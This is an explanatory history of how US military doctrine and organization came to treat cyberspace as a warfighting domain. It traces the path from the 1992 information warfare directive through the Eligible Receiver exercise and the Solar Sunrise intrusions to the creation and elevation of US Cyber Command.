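# How the US Military Came to Treat Cyberspace as a Warfighting Domain, and Why It Took So Long

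## What does it mean to recognize cyberspace as a warfighting domain, and how long did it take?

In US military usage, cyberspace means networked computer systems, the data they store and exchange, and the physical equipment they run on. The US armed forces treat it as a warfighting domain, an arena like land, sea, air or space in which they plan and conduct operations and for which they organize forces. US Cyber Command, based at Fort Meade, Maryland, directs operations in cyberspace. It defends the Defense Department's networks, supports other commanders with cyber operations, and defends the country against major cyberattacks.

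In the mid-1990s the department had no such command or official category, although it had good evidence that outsiders could get into its computers. The clearest evidence came in June 1997, when a National Security Agency (NSA) team playing the enemy in an exercise called Eligible Receiver broke into the systems of several military headquarters. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command twelve years later, in June 2009. Other measures of the delay are much shorter or much longer, because "recognition" can mean anything from a general taking a warning seriously to Congress paying for thousands of specialists.

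### Who builds forces and who uses them

The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force (created in 2019) are services. A service recruits and trains people, buys their equipment and manages their careers, but it generally does not direct wars. Combatant commands do that. They are joint headquarters that use units supplied by the services and answer to the Secretary of Defense and the president. Some cover a region. US Central Command, for example, runs operations in the Middle East with Army brigades, Navy ships and Air Force squadrons. Others cover a function worldwide, as US Strategic Command does with nuclear deterrence. A sub-unified command is a joint headquarters one level down, inside a combatant command.

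The same split holds in cyberspace. According to the historian Michael Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, each service had to build a quota of cyber teams, with 42 standard work roles to fill. Cyber Command and the other combatant commands then employed the teams.

The Joint Staff, which assists the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's senior military adviser), drafts strategy and plans but commands no troops. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified US systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the networks that the whole Defense Department shares. Both agencies are formally combat support agencies. They held much of the military's expertise on networks, but neither could command a fleet or an Army division.

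That limit follows from a distinction every service makes between warfighting and warfighting support. Infantry officers, fighter pilots and ship captains are warfighters, while communications, computing and intelligence traditionally count as support. The label affects both promotions and budgets. In July 1997, a month after Eligible Receiver, an Army task force on officer careers reported that promotion boards tended to pick officers with warfighting backgrounds over technical specialists. The Joint Chiefs write a national military strategy partly so that service chiefs and combatant commanders can use it to work out which capabilities they need, and an activity that the strategy treats as background has a weaker claim on a service's budget.

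Authority may matter most. A specialist who finds a security flaw in a combat unit's computers can recommend a repair, but if the repair means taking a system offline during an operation, someone in the chain of command has to order it.

Network specialists had a further difficulty because their work was divided among different groups. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Information Operations* (1996), which replaced an earlier directive that December, gave an official definition of network attack. *CRYPTOLOG 135* (1997), an issue of the NSA's internal journal, reproduces the definition, which covers operations that disrupt, degrade, deny or destroy the information in computers and networks, or the machines themselves. Network defense means protecting one's own systems against such operations, and network exploitation means entering someone else's system to collect information, preferably without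 being noticed. Attack and exploitation begin with the same break-in, and a good defender needs to know how it works. But exploitation was intelligence work, attack was a military operation, and communications staff did much of the daily work of defense.

### What the word "domain" adds

Calling cyberspace a warfighting domain means treating networks as a place where forces fight, rather than as equipment they use. Maintaining equipment is a support job, however important, but a place where forces fight requires commanders, doctrine and trained units. Warner interprets the Joint Chiefs' use of "domain" to mean that the systems handling digital data had together become a place where states could use force to coerce one another.

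The Air Force made a version of this argument early. In 1995 its *Cornerstones of Information Warfare* proposed that information could count as a "realm," as land, sea, air and space do. It compared information with the air before the Wright brothers, which existed but was not a place for practical, widespread military operations until the technology arrived. It then applied the structure of air doctrine to information: gain control of the realm, exploit that control against the enemy, and use it to make one's own forces more effective. General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, publicly called information operations "the fifth dimension of warfare," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Warfare in the Information Age*.

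Their realm was information, though, which they defined without reference to any technology. They counted both bombing a telephone exchange and destroying its software as information warfare. That realm is much broader than cyberspace, which matters for any count of years that starts in 1995.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations* (2006), a classified document that the government has since released in part, gives a definition closer to present usage. It defines cyberspace as a domain in which people use electronics and electromagnetic signals to store, change and pass on data through networked systems and their physical equipment. The strategy also lists what sets this domain apart. People built it and have to maintain it. They can deliberately change its underlying structure at short notice, so an open target may soon be closed. Natural and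 political boundaries do little to slow an operation.

Risk also spreads differently in cyberspace, where, the drafters wrote, "a risk accepted by one is a risk assumed by all." An Army base that neglects its fences endangers mainly itself, but one that neglects its passwords may let an intruder into everything connected to it. If risk is shared this way, there is reason to give a single commander power over every service's networks, the arrangement the services had the most reason to resist.

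### Five steps, with dates

Since "recognition" covers so much, it helps to split it into steps that leave a trace in the record:

- Warning: senior officials accept that the danger is real.
- Naming: official strategy or doctrine describes the arena as one in which the military operates.
- Responsibility: a particular organization has the job.
- Authority: that organization can direct others, including services that would prefer to run their own networks.
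- Resources: it has the people and money to do what its orders require.

Most of the dates below come from U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*, an official chronology. The last column shows how far each date is from Eligible Receiver, when warnings became hard to dispute inside the Pentagon.

| Date | Milestone | Step | Time from Eligible Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | Classified Defense Department directive on information warfare | Naming, of a much broader category | 4½ years before |
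| 1995 | Air Force paper describing information as a "realm" | Naming, by one service | 2 years before |
| June 1997 | Eligible Receiver | Warning | 0 |
| December 1998 | Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense (JTF-CND), the first joint cyber organization | Responsibility, for defense | 1½ years |
| 2004 | "Domain" in the National Military Strategy | Naming, for all the services | 7 years |
| June 2009 | Gates memo ordering Cyber Command | Responsibility, for attack and defense together; some authority | 12 years |
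| May 2010 | Cyber Command's initial operation | Responsibility | 13 years |
| November 2010 | Declaration of full operation | Authority and resources, on paper | 13½ years |
| May 2018 | Elevation to full combatant command | Authority | 21 years |

These dates are disputed, including the date of the first warning. According to Cyber Command's own chronology, the military first recognized that it needed comprehensive computer security in 1972, and by 1995 defense leaders had publicly admitted that attackers could reach military networks remotely. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022), President Reagan asked the Pentagon in 1983 whether the plot of the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer, could happen, and was told that something much like it already had, in 1979. Counting from 1972, it took 37 years to reach the Gates memo, but there was no global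 internet to defend in 1972. Eligible Receiver, an exercise that the Joint Staff itself organized, is a better starting point because it showed the weakness of working headquarters.

The point at which the military named cyberspace a domain is even harder to date. The directive of December 1992 gave information warfare an official place in policy but did not make computer networks a domain of their own. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon 1992 Memo Detailed Information Warfare Strategy* (2014), it called for offensive capabilities to exploit and corrupt enemy systems, and leaned toward attack from the start. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *The National Military Strategy of the United States of America* (2004) that the armed forces must be able to operate across "the air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains of the battlespace." Official histories treat this as the moment the military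 recognized cyberspace as a domain.

The phrase stands out less in the document itself. It occurs in a passage on securing the battlespace, in a strategy whose first priority was the war on terrorism. The strategy's list of capabilities for applying force includes air, land, sea, special operations, information and space, but not cyberspace. Elsewhere the strategy refers to "physical and information domains," an older way of dividing them.

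Joint doctrine, the guidance on how commanders should operate, took longer to follow. When the Joint Chiefs issued their cyberspace strategy in December 2006, they noted that the main publication on joint operations still recognized four domains (air, land, maritime and space) plus an "information environment." The department's official dictionary still called cyberspace a "notional environment." In July 2011 the Pentagon announced the change again. WYSO's *Pentagon Strategy Prepares For War In Cyberspace* (2011) reported a plan to treat cyberspace "as an operational domain," and the Associated Press (2011), which had reviewed a draft, described the strategy as formally declaring a new domain of warfare. By then Cyber Command had been running for more than a year. Plausible dates for the naming are therefore 1995, 2004 and 2011, a span of sixteen years.

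The military assigned responsibility for cyberspace quickly but then reorganized it repeatedly. JTF-CND took on the defense of the department's networks a year and a half after Eligible Receiver. Around the turn of 2000 (Cyber Command says by the end of 1999, Warner says 2000), it gained the military's small group of network attack planners and became responsible for both attack and defense. In 2004, the year of the "domain" sentence, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld separated the two jobs again after about four years together. The director of DISA headed defense and the director of the NSA headed offense, both under Strategic Command. Gates later reunited them in a larger organization.

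The Gates order, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009), shows how a command can exist before it has much power. Gates told the services and the other combatant commands that they still had to follow Cyber Command's direction on operating and defending the department's global network. He also specified that he was reinforcing Strategic Command's authorities, not expanding them. He wanted the command to begin operating by October 2009 and be fully operational a year later.

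Cyber Command missed both deadlines. Initial operation slipped to 21 May 2010 while General Keith Alexander, the NSA director whom Gates wanted as commander, waited for confirmation. On 21 September 2010 General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command and Alexander's superior, advised Gates against declaring full operation on 1 October. His memo, U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command (USCYBERCOM)* (2010), gives two main reasons. Alexander lacked adequate authorities for all his assigned missions, and the military lacked enough cyber forces for three of the six, including offensive operations and support for other commanders' plans. Six weeks later the U.S. Department of Defense's *Cyber Command Achieves Full Operational Capability* (2010) announced that the command had completed the critical tasks needed for its mission. The government may have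 closed some of the gaps in those six weeks, but it is very unlikely to have trained enough additional forces.

Warner's staffing figures support Chilton. The two merged organizations brought just over five hundred positions to a headquarters that planners expected to need more than nine hundred. The large increase came in late 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter approved a Cyber Mission Force of 133 teams and 6,187 positions. The services took until 2016 to form the teams and until mid-2018 to bring them all to full capability. Judged by resources, 2012 is a fair date for the decision and 2018 for the result.

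Until May 2018, Cyber Command was subordinate to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear weapons. It was then elevated to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. President Trump had ordered the change in an August 2017 memorandum, which also made Cyber Command responsible for joint training standards and for providing cyber forces to other commanders (Federal Register, 2017).

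### What the intervals measure

After Eligible Receiver, the military took eighteen months to make someone responsible for defending its networks and about seven years to call cyberspace a domain in joint strategy. It took twelve years to order that attack and defense be placed under one permanent command, fifteen to approve a large force, and almost twenty-one to make that command a full combatant command. Each of these is a correct answer to how long recognition took, so critics and defenders of the Pentagon's pace can both cite a figure that supports them.

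It took nine years, from the Air Force paper of 1995 to the strategy of 2004, for one service's idea to enter a document covering all the services. That figure is slightly unfair to the Joint Chiefs, because they adopted a narrower idea than the Air Force had proposed.

The intervals between steps were uneven. JTF-CND came after eighteen months, the 2004 strategy a little over five years later, the Gates memo five years after that, and elevation nearly nine years after the memo. The longest wait came after the argument over whether to have a cyber command was won. The steps were also out of logical order. The military had an organization for network defense more than five years before it had an official name for the place being defended, and it declared its cyber command fully operational two years before anyone approved most of its forces.

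The twelve years from June 1997 to June 2009 are the most useful period for studying why the change took so long. They begin with Eligible Receiver, which gave senior officers evidence they could not easily dismiss, and end with an order that combined attack and defense and required the services to comply. Twelve years may not be slow for a reorganization of that size, and the military was not idle in that time. But in the first year, the officials who had to respond to Eligible Receiver were working with categories that barely included computers.

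## How did doctrine classify computer attack and defense before "domain" was adopted?

The officials who had to respond to Eligible Receiver could draw on two bodies of thought about computers, and neither treated a network as a place where forces fight. Computer scientists had studied break-ins since the 1960s as a problem of faulty machines and poorly trained users. Officers who wrote about information in war focused on an enemy commander's ability to see, decide and give orders, and thought mostly about radios, radar and headquarters buildings.

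Technical work on computer security came first. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, intelligence organizations sent "tiger teams" to break into several of the most advanced computer systems, and the teams got in every time. Computer scientists blamed complexity, because any large system contained errors and an intruder needed only one. The NSA and the Air Force funded research into systems whose security could be proved mathematically, but it did not succeed. The NSA then began rating commercial products, and in 1987 a federal committee ordered agencies to handle national security information only on operating systems with a certain rating by 1992. The required rating was modest, and the people who ran military networks generally did not know how to build a secure network out of approved machines.

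On 2 November 1988 the Internet worm became the first self-copying program to seriously disrupt the internet, then mainly a research network sponsored by the Defense Department. Within three months Carnegie Mellon University had a federally funded center to coordinate responses to such incidents, and military units and the nuclear weapons laboratories soon formed their own response teams. These teams found intrusions that nobody else would have noticed. A team at the Department of Energy helped discover that intruders had entered at least 34 Defense Department computers between April 1990 and May 1991.

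Investigators traced the intrusions to teenagers in the Netherlands who called themselves "High Tech for Peace" and had got into a system for managing military supplies. While US forces were preparing for the 1991 Gulf War, the teenagers offered to let Saddam Hussein use what they had found, for $1 million. Iraq never accepted, but if it had, the hackers could have interfered with deliveries to the troops. So by 1991 the government had evidence of a specific way a computer intrusion could affect a war.

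### The five elements

Nineteen months after the last of those intrusions, the Pentagon issued its first directive on information warfare, the classified document of December 1992. It defined the subject as a competition between opposing information systems and gave computer networks little or no attention. The directive built on five older activities:

- operations security, which means keeping plans and preparations from the enemy;
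- military deception;
- psychological operations, which try to influence what foreign soldiers and civilians believe;
- electronic warfare, such as jamming radar;
- physical destruction.

The Joint Chiefs repeated the list in a March 1993 policy memorandum under the name "command and control warfare." The armed forces had practiced all five for years, as the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Information Warfare/Information Operations Study* (1995) pointed out, but the instruction to coordinate them was new.

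Computers barely figured partly because of the Gulf War, which the military had just won. Officers who called it the first information war meant satellites, airborne reconnaissance and the bombing of Iraqi command posts. Another reason was that the list grouped activities by their target, the enemy's system of command, regardless of whether a commander lost contact with his troops because of a bomb, a jammer or a false message. A computer intrusion could serve as one more method. But an attack on a supply database, like the one the Dutch teenagers could have carried out, fell outside the scheme because it would have delayed shipments without affecting anyone's ability to command.

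In late 1995 the services were still arguing about what the terms meant. The 1993 memorandum described command and control warfare as the strategy for carrying out information warfare on the battlefield. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, many readers took this to mean that the military had no other part in information warfare, and the services planned differently as a result. The Joint Staff had also divided the work, with one office handling offensive programs and another defensive ones. The essay *What Is Information Warfare?* argued that information warfare did not exist as a separate technique. It distinguished seven forms of conflict, among them electronic, psychological and command-and-control warfare, each of which was presented as information warfare.

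### Warnings about systems the military did not own

Meanwhile, outside advisers were describing a danger that the five elements did not cover. In February 1994 the Joint Security Commission, which the Secretary of Defense and the director of central intelligence had set up, called the security of information systems and networks the major security challenge of the decade. It stressed that the military depended on infrastructure it neither owned nor controlled. The same year, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, warned that the department depended on commercial satellites and the internet and was spending far too little on defending its information systems.

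In 1995 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, ran a tabletop exercise about a hypothetical clash with Iran. According to Warner, the exercise suggested that a state with a much weaker military could use computer attacks to get past US forces and strike pipelines and electric grids in the United States. RAND concluded that US territory might no longer be a sanctuary. The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in 1996 and warned of a "tunnel of vulnerability."

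The exercise used an invented scenario, so it shows what experts thought possible but is weak evidence of what Iran could have done in 1995. The two 1994 warnings had better support because the department did rely on commercial networks. At a conference in October 1995, a journalist heard Pentagon skeptics joke that information warfare was just "computer security with money."

### How each service answered

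The Air Force went furthest. It opened an Information Warfare Center in San Antonio in September 1993, with staff drawn largely from signals intelligence. In 1994, Air Force planners looked for a way to fly aircraft into Haiti undetected during a planned US intervention. Haiti's air defenses communicated by telephone, and a junior officer who had once manipulated phone systems to get free calls found a way to tie up every line in the country. Haiti's military rulers agreed to step down before anyone tried it, but the plan impressed Major General Kenneth Minihan, then head of Air Force intelligence units in San Antonio. He began to lobby for a fighting unit specializing in such work.

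*Cornerstones of Information Warfare*, the 1995 paper that compared information with air and space, supplied the theory for computer attack. Its author, Major Andrew Weaver, added a sixth element, information attack, to the official five. Deception and jamming work by changing what the enemy observes. Weaver argued that an attacker inside the enemy's computers could change the stored information directly, without the enemy having to observe anything, and perhaps more cheaply and reliably than by bombing. This difference separates computer attack from the older activities, and Weaver identified it two years before Eligible Receiver.

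In August 1995 the Air Force ordered the formation of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. It operated under Title 10 of US law, shorthand for military operations, rather than Title 50, shorthand for intelligence. Colonel Walter Rhoads, a fighter pilot, commanded the squadron, and Weaver ran its operations. Five of the first ten members had a background in computers or networking. In April 1996 the team took a three-day course on how networks work.

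The squadron had defensive and offensive missions but could discuss only the defensive one in public. In the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), the transcript of a panel of early commanders, Rhoads recalled that about 70 percent of his people worked on defense, while offense took about 70 percent of mission time. He also remembered talk on the Air Staff about treating cyberspace as a domain, which those involved understood to be only "a vision."

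The defense performed poorly in Blue Flag, an Air Force exercise for command staffs. A National Research Council committee watched the 1998 exercise and reported that the squadron's red team, which played the attacker, had overwhelmed its defenders. It downloaded the air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions, before the staff had transmitted it. Rhoads described a similar attack, in which his team got the order within a two-hour window, but he thought it happened in February 1996. He may have been describing a separate exercise. If there was only one, the committee's date is more likely to be right, since the squadron had not yet taken its first networking course in February 1996.

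The committee criticized the squadron for making members serve on defense before they could move to offense, whereas the NSA made its staff learn to break codes before they could design them. The committee thought defense was the harder and more important job, and that a military that admired attackers might be slow to see this. In June 1998, less than three years after the squadron was created, senior Air Force leaders closed it as they reorganized information operations to save money and positions. It had been the first US unit created to fight through computers, and most of its work went to an intelligence unit in San Antonio.

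Navy leaders agreed that networks were becoming more important but mostly rejected the idea that they were a new place to fight. The U.S. Navy's *Implementing Instruction for Information Warfare/Command and Control Warfare (IW/C2W)* (1995) put both the Pentagon's 1992 directive and the Joint Chiefs' 1993 memorandum into effect. Each Navy battle group already had an officer responsible for space and electronic warfare, and over the next decade the Navy renamed that job twice, ending with "information warfare commander." Robert Gourley, a naval intelligence officer, objected to talk of cyberwarriors, arguing that nobody could "fight in cyberspace any more than we can walk inside a Picasso painting." He expected the main benefit to be intelligence, like that from Allied codebreaking in the Second World War.

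Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski had the most influence on how the Navy thought about computers. With John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, he proposed "network-centric warfare," in which commanders would plan around the connections among ships, submarines and aircraft instead of around each vessel. Cebrowski took computers as seriously as Weaver did, but he saw them as a way to make the existing fleet more effective, much as they had made businesses more productive. That view gives a navy good reason to connect everything, but less reason to create a force to fight for control of those connections.

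The Army used the term "information operations" and avoided the word "warfare" because information mattered in peacekeeping and in dealings with the press as well as in combat, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center. A draft Pentagon directive urged the services to get by with less information so that they could keep operating on damaged networks. The Army, which was planning digital links from corps headquarters down to the individual soldier, expected to need more. It therefore included its own information systems in the concept, along with intelligence and command and control warfare. Its 1996 field manual listed corrupted databases and malicious software among the ways to attack an information system. The manual placed all this in a "global information environment" that surrounded military operations, rather than in a domain beside land, sea and air.

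### One category for hackers and leaflets

The Defense Department settled the terminology in a December 1996 directive, which also gave network attack its official definition. Warner writes that the Joint Chiefs decided that year to treat offensive and defensive cyber operations as parts of information operations, but the main text is the department's directive, and the Joint Chiefs' own 1996 publication was still about command and control warfare. The directive defined information operations as any action to affect an adversary's information or protect one's own, in peace or war. Information warfare became the part that takes place in a crisis or conflict. The directive listed activities on land, at sea, in the air and in space as things that information operations affect, but did not add cyberspace as a fifth place.

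The grouping made sense for planners. Misleading an enemy headquarters may require a false radio signal, a rumor and a disabled telephone exchange on the same night, and one staff should coordinate them. The grouping worked less well for building a force. People who write leaflets for foreign soldiers and people who look for flaws in server software need different training and equipment, and neither can do the other's job. Computer defense also requires a round-the-clock watch, which leaflet units don't have to keep.

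Divided responsibilities added to the difficulty. An assistant secretary of defense oversaw information operations, but had to work with a second official on psychological operations and deception and a third on electronic warfare. DISA oversaw the protection of shared systems, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied intelligence for choosing targets, the NSA assessed threats and vulnerabilities, and each service wrote its own doctrine and trained its own people. The directive also applied to the combatant commands, but it had no separate section on their commanders' responsibilities.

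The NSA did gain from the change, receiving delegated authority for network attack technology around this time. Its staff journal, *Cryptolog Vol 23 No 1*, described this as a natural companion to the agency's work of spying on networks and protecting them. The issue forecast major changes in the workforce and noted that there was still confusion about the history of information warfare four years after the Pentagon had first defined the term.

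### From "fight the net" to an official definition

The idea that networks were something to fight for entered high-level policy through information operations. In October 2003 Rumsfeld approved a classified *Information Operations Roadmap*. As Warner describes it, the department would "fight the net" as it would a weapons system. Rumsfeld wanted networks run like a ship whose crew expects damage and keeps it in action during repairs, so that under attack they would lose functions gradually instead of collapsing. Earlier policy had mostly told administrators to keep intruders out. The roadmap assumed that some would get in, and a commander would then have to decide which functions to save.

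The Joint Chiefs then referred to a cyberspace domain in 2004, but Denny (2013), an Air Force colonel, writes in the monograph *The Cyberspace Domain* that the Defense Department declared cyberspace a domain in 2005. The Air Force had used the word cyberspace tentatively. Its information operations doctrine described operating in air, space and, increasingly, "cyberspace," with quotation marks around the last term.

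The Department of Defense continued to classify computer network operations as information operations after the military began calling cyberspace a domain. In August 2006 the department replaced its 1996 directive with *Information Operations (IO)* (2006), and four months later the Joint Chiefs issued their strategy for cyberspace as a domain. For several years, official policy therefore classified computer network operations in two ways, by what they did to an adversary's information and by where they happened.

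Deputy Secretary of Defense Gordon England approved a new definition of cyberspace in May 2008. The 2006 strategy had defined it by the use of electronics and electromagnetic signals, which could include much of radio and radar. The new definition focused on infrastructure, describing cyberspace as a global domain of interdependent networks, including the internet, telecommunications, computer systems and the processors built into other machines. It also placed that domain "within the information environment," an older concept.

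The department's dictionary changed more slowly. Denny quotes its 2011 definition of information operations, which still listed five core capabilities: electronic warfare, computer network operations, deception, operations security and psychological operations (by then renamed). Since the early 1990s, the list had dropped physical destruction and added computer network operations. The 2012 edition removed the list. By Warner's account, joint doctrine did not remove cyberspace missions from the information operations category until 2018.

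### Delay or shelter?

The information operations category protected work on computer attack and defense, and the best evidence is the lack of operational units before the category existed. Computer security had been a recognized field since 1967, with its own experts, research money and product ratings, but in twenty-five years it had not produced a single unit with an operational mission. Within three years of the 1992 directive, the Air Force, Navy and Army had all set up information warfare organizations, and the Air Force had ordered a squadron. People who described information warfare as computer security with money were conceding that the new label attracted money. The label also brought in people with standing among combat officers. In 1997 the Joint Staff gave information operations its own division, under another fighter pilot, and that division monitored Eligible Receiver and helped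 design JTF-CND.

Defense benefited less than offense from this classification. Attacking an enemy's telephone system fit easily into a scheme for disrupting enemy command, but maintaining thousands of computers did not, and protecting the civilian infrastructure that worried RAND and the Defense Science Board fit even less well. The category probably did delay work on defense, by encouraging officers to see networks mainly as a way to reach an adversary.

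It also left commanders without a body of guidance written for networks. *National Cyber Doctrine* (2010) argued that the Pentagon was formulating Cyber Command's missions without adequate doctrine. The Joint Chiefs did not issue a publication on cyberspace operations until February 2013, and they kept it within the military until October 2014, according to FCW's *New cyber doctrine shows more offense, transparency* (2014). Before that publication, the relevant guidance was scattered across more than a dozen others, according to UNICOM Government, a technology vendor relaying a radio reporter's account.

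The military created its cyber organizations without waiting for its doctrine to change. It set up JTF-CND in 1998 and ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, while its definitions still grouped network specialists with deception and psychological operations. If this classification had been the main obstacle, the military should not have been able to do either until it changed. Treating computer attack and defense as part of information operations was probably useful until about 1998 and increasingly inconvenient afterward, but it can explain only a small part of the twelve years between Eligible Receiver and the Gates memo.

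## What did Eligible Receiver and the 1998 intrusions change?

Kenneth Minihan, the Air Force general who had lobbied for a computer warfare unit, kept trying to persuade senior officers that intruders could disrupt military operations. He had little success as the Air Force's intelligence chief or as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In February 1996 he became director of the NSA, where staff could break into military computers and show commanders what they had found. He proposed that they do so in Eligible Receiver, a series of no-notice exercises that had never included a computer intrusion. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs used the series to test how headquarters handled a crisis.

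The plan needed legal approval because NSA employees would be breaking into working US systems. Richard Marshall, then the NSA's senior lawyer, told Security Magazine in 2017 that he had to convince the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department, and later Attorney General Janet Reno. They wanted to know that the exercise would not bring down the internet, break any law or expose secret techniques. Under the rules, the red team of about 25 people could use only publicly available tools.

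Brigadier General John Campbell, the fighter pilot who headed the Joint Staff's new information operations division, said at the Atlantic Council panel in 2012 that the team had explored the department's networks for about six months before the attack, which was much shorter. He said the team left a small file in each system it entered as proof of access.

### Four days in June

Eligible Receiver began on 9 June 1997. The red team played hackers working for North Korea and Iran, and in some documents Cuba, who were trying to force Washington to change its policies toward those countries. The first phase took place only on paper. The hackers attacked power systems and overloaded telephone lines, including the 911 emergency service, in several US cities to frighten the public into demanding action. Planners based the attacks on weaknesses they had found in public sources, such as control systems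 that could let an outsider reach a power company's equipment.

The second phase involved real intrusions. According to the Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a later set of Joint Staff briefing slides, the priority targets were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Defense Logistics Agency, and the Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations commands. The red team got into many of their computers, changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted telephone service. Each afternoon the participants watched a professionally produced mock news broadcast on the day's events.

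The scenario also included physical attacks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) described newly declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental research group at George Washington University. In one document, attackers take four civilians hostage in an assault on satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii. In another, North Korean commandos and Iranian accomplices hijack a ship, the MV *National Pride*. Martelle concludes that role players staged the hijacking at sea, but the document is an update on events inside the scenario, so it is better evidence of what the planners wrote than of what anyone did on a ship.

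The organizers of Eligible Receiver had scheduled two weeks for the exercise and kept two more in reserve. They stopped after four days because the red team had already succeeded. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said in a video made for the after-action report that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his team had done only about 30 percent of what it could have.

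### How strong the evidence was

Much of the exercise stayed classified for two decades, so most of what the public knew about it came from journalists and participants. The best-known account, in Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, covers the attacks on infrastructure and military networks but leaves out the physical attacks. The declassified slides confirm the dates, the main targets and the use of common hacker tools. They also clearly distinguish the simulated attacks from the real ones, which retellings sometimes fail to do.

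Other well-known details have weaker support. Security Magazine reported that the red team gained full control of systems on more than 35 government networks and found foreign spies already inside some of them. William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, recalled that most people reacted to the news of spies with disbelief. The Joint Staff's slides include neither claim. Campbell remembered the exercise lasting about ten days, but the slides date it to 9–13 June and are more reliable than a fifteen-year-old memory.

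Eligible Receiver was therefore strong evidence about military networks but weak evidence about the power grid. A skeptic could also say that the military had learned only what skilled NSA employees could do with months to prepare and no fear of arrest. The ban on secret tools weakens this objection, but it does not establish how many foreign governments had people with comparable skills in 1997, or whether any would have attacked.

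Some of the weaknesses took little skill to exploit. Staff gave out their passwords over the telephone or threw them in the trash, where the red team found them. Administrators had not fixed well-known software flaws.

The defenders also responded slowly. Abernethy reported that the intrusion detection systems had worked well but that reports of the intrusions arrived two weeks late, a delay more than three times as long as the exercise. The Joint Staff's slides, however, list "little capability" to detect or assess attacks among the main findings. Both can be true if individual sensors raised alarms but nobody combined the alarms quickly enough to recognize an attack.

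### Recommendations without a recipient

The technical response was fast. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a partly censored briefing from that summer, includes a schedule of specialists' visits to the affected headquarters. The first visits, to the Special Operations and Pacific commands, were on 23 June, ten days after the exercise ended. The NSA had already given DISA about 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities. The Secretary of Defense was due to receive a briefing on 3 July.

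The rest of the briefing divides the follow-up work among many organizations. The Joint Staff would work out what organizational changes the military needed, and combatant commands would test solutions in their own exercises. The Secretary's office would refine policy and set up a working group with the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. National-level bodies would take up the rest. Each assignment was sensible, but the briefing made no one responsible for the whole effort.

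Campbell ran into this problem when his division began presenting its recommendations to General Peter Pace, the Joint Staff's director of operations. The recommendations concerned organizations that, as Campbell put it, "were scattered all over the map." Pace ended the meeting early and sent the briefers away to find out who should lead.

In November 1997, the services' operations deputies, the senior officers who prepare decisions for the Joint Chiefs, were still considering who should take charge of defending military networks. They looked at the Joint Staff's response cell, which already handled major computer incidents, and at DISA, the NSA and the combatant commands. No combatant command was an obvious choice, and the other candidates had no power to command. Campbell recalled that the services did not want any outside agency telling them how to run their networks, and that giving the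 job to DISA or the NSA "was a non-starter."

The services were partly protecting their territory. They also had a practical reason, because an order to disconnect a network could interrupt an operation that DISA knew nothing about. But their position ruled out the organizations that best understood the problem, and no other organization had both the skill and the authority, so someone would have to create one.

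Money and staff were also short. Marshall said the military postponed acting on some of the exercise's lessons for policy and resource reasons. The final observation report, the subject of the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021), described a conflict between the department's shrinking technical staff and its growing responsibilities.

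### Solar Sunrise

On 3 February 1998, monitors at the Air Force Information Warfare Center noticed an intrusion at Andrews Air Force Base. The intruders had exploited a well-known flaw in Solaris, an operating system that many military servers used, and investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. At one base after another, the intruders probed a server for the flaw, used it to get in, installed a program that collected data such as passwords, and came back later to retrieve the data. They concentrated on domain name servers, the machines that translate network names into numerical addresses.

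The timing alarmed the Pentagon because US forces were preparing for possible operations against Iraq. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates. Routing through Harvard and other universities hid its origin, and legal restrictions slowed attempts to trace it. The attackers had not reached classified war plans, but the military's transportation, finance, medical, personnel and logistics systems all depended on the unclassified network they had entered. The Joint Staff's slides list a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case and "hackers" as the most likely explanation.

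On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-olds in California. On 18 March Israeli police arrested a third hacker, who called himself "The Analyzer" and may have coached them. One of the Californians said they had done it for the power. The hackers had caused no serious damage, but for more than three weeks the military could not tell whether it was dealing with teenagers or a state.

Solar Sunrise was a minor attack, but it confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver. It showed that even two high school students, without the NSA's expertise, could get into the military's computers. It also showed how little the department had changed in the eight months since the exercise. The Joint Staff concluded again that legal questions were unresolved, that the department had no effective warning system and that its organization made it slow to react. The Joint Staff now recommended a standing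 response team.

Soon after the discovery, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre called a meeting of about 30 people and asked, "Who's in charge?" Campbell, who later could not remember whether he had volunteered, got the job of finding an answer. He said that such meetings had been taking place for about a decade and that somebody usually asked the same question.

Unlike earlier questioners, Hamre had the rank to insist on an answer. Campbell doubted that the effort would have succeeded without Hamre and Admiral Dennis Blair, the director of the Joint Staff. Discussions about who should lead had started before Solar Sunrise, so the intrusion did not begin the reform, but it probably made further delay harder to defend.

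### San Antonio or Washington

By May 1998 planners had settled on a joint task force, a temporary headquarters with members from several services and a limited mission. Campbell and his colleagues took care to make it "doctrinally correct." Under joint doctrine, a task force has a commander who can receive authority over other units. Using a task force also let planners avoid deciding which combatant command should own the mission permanently.

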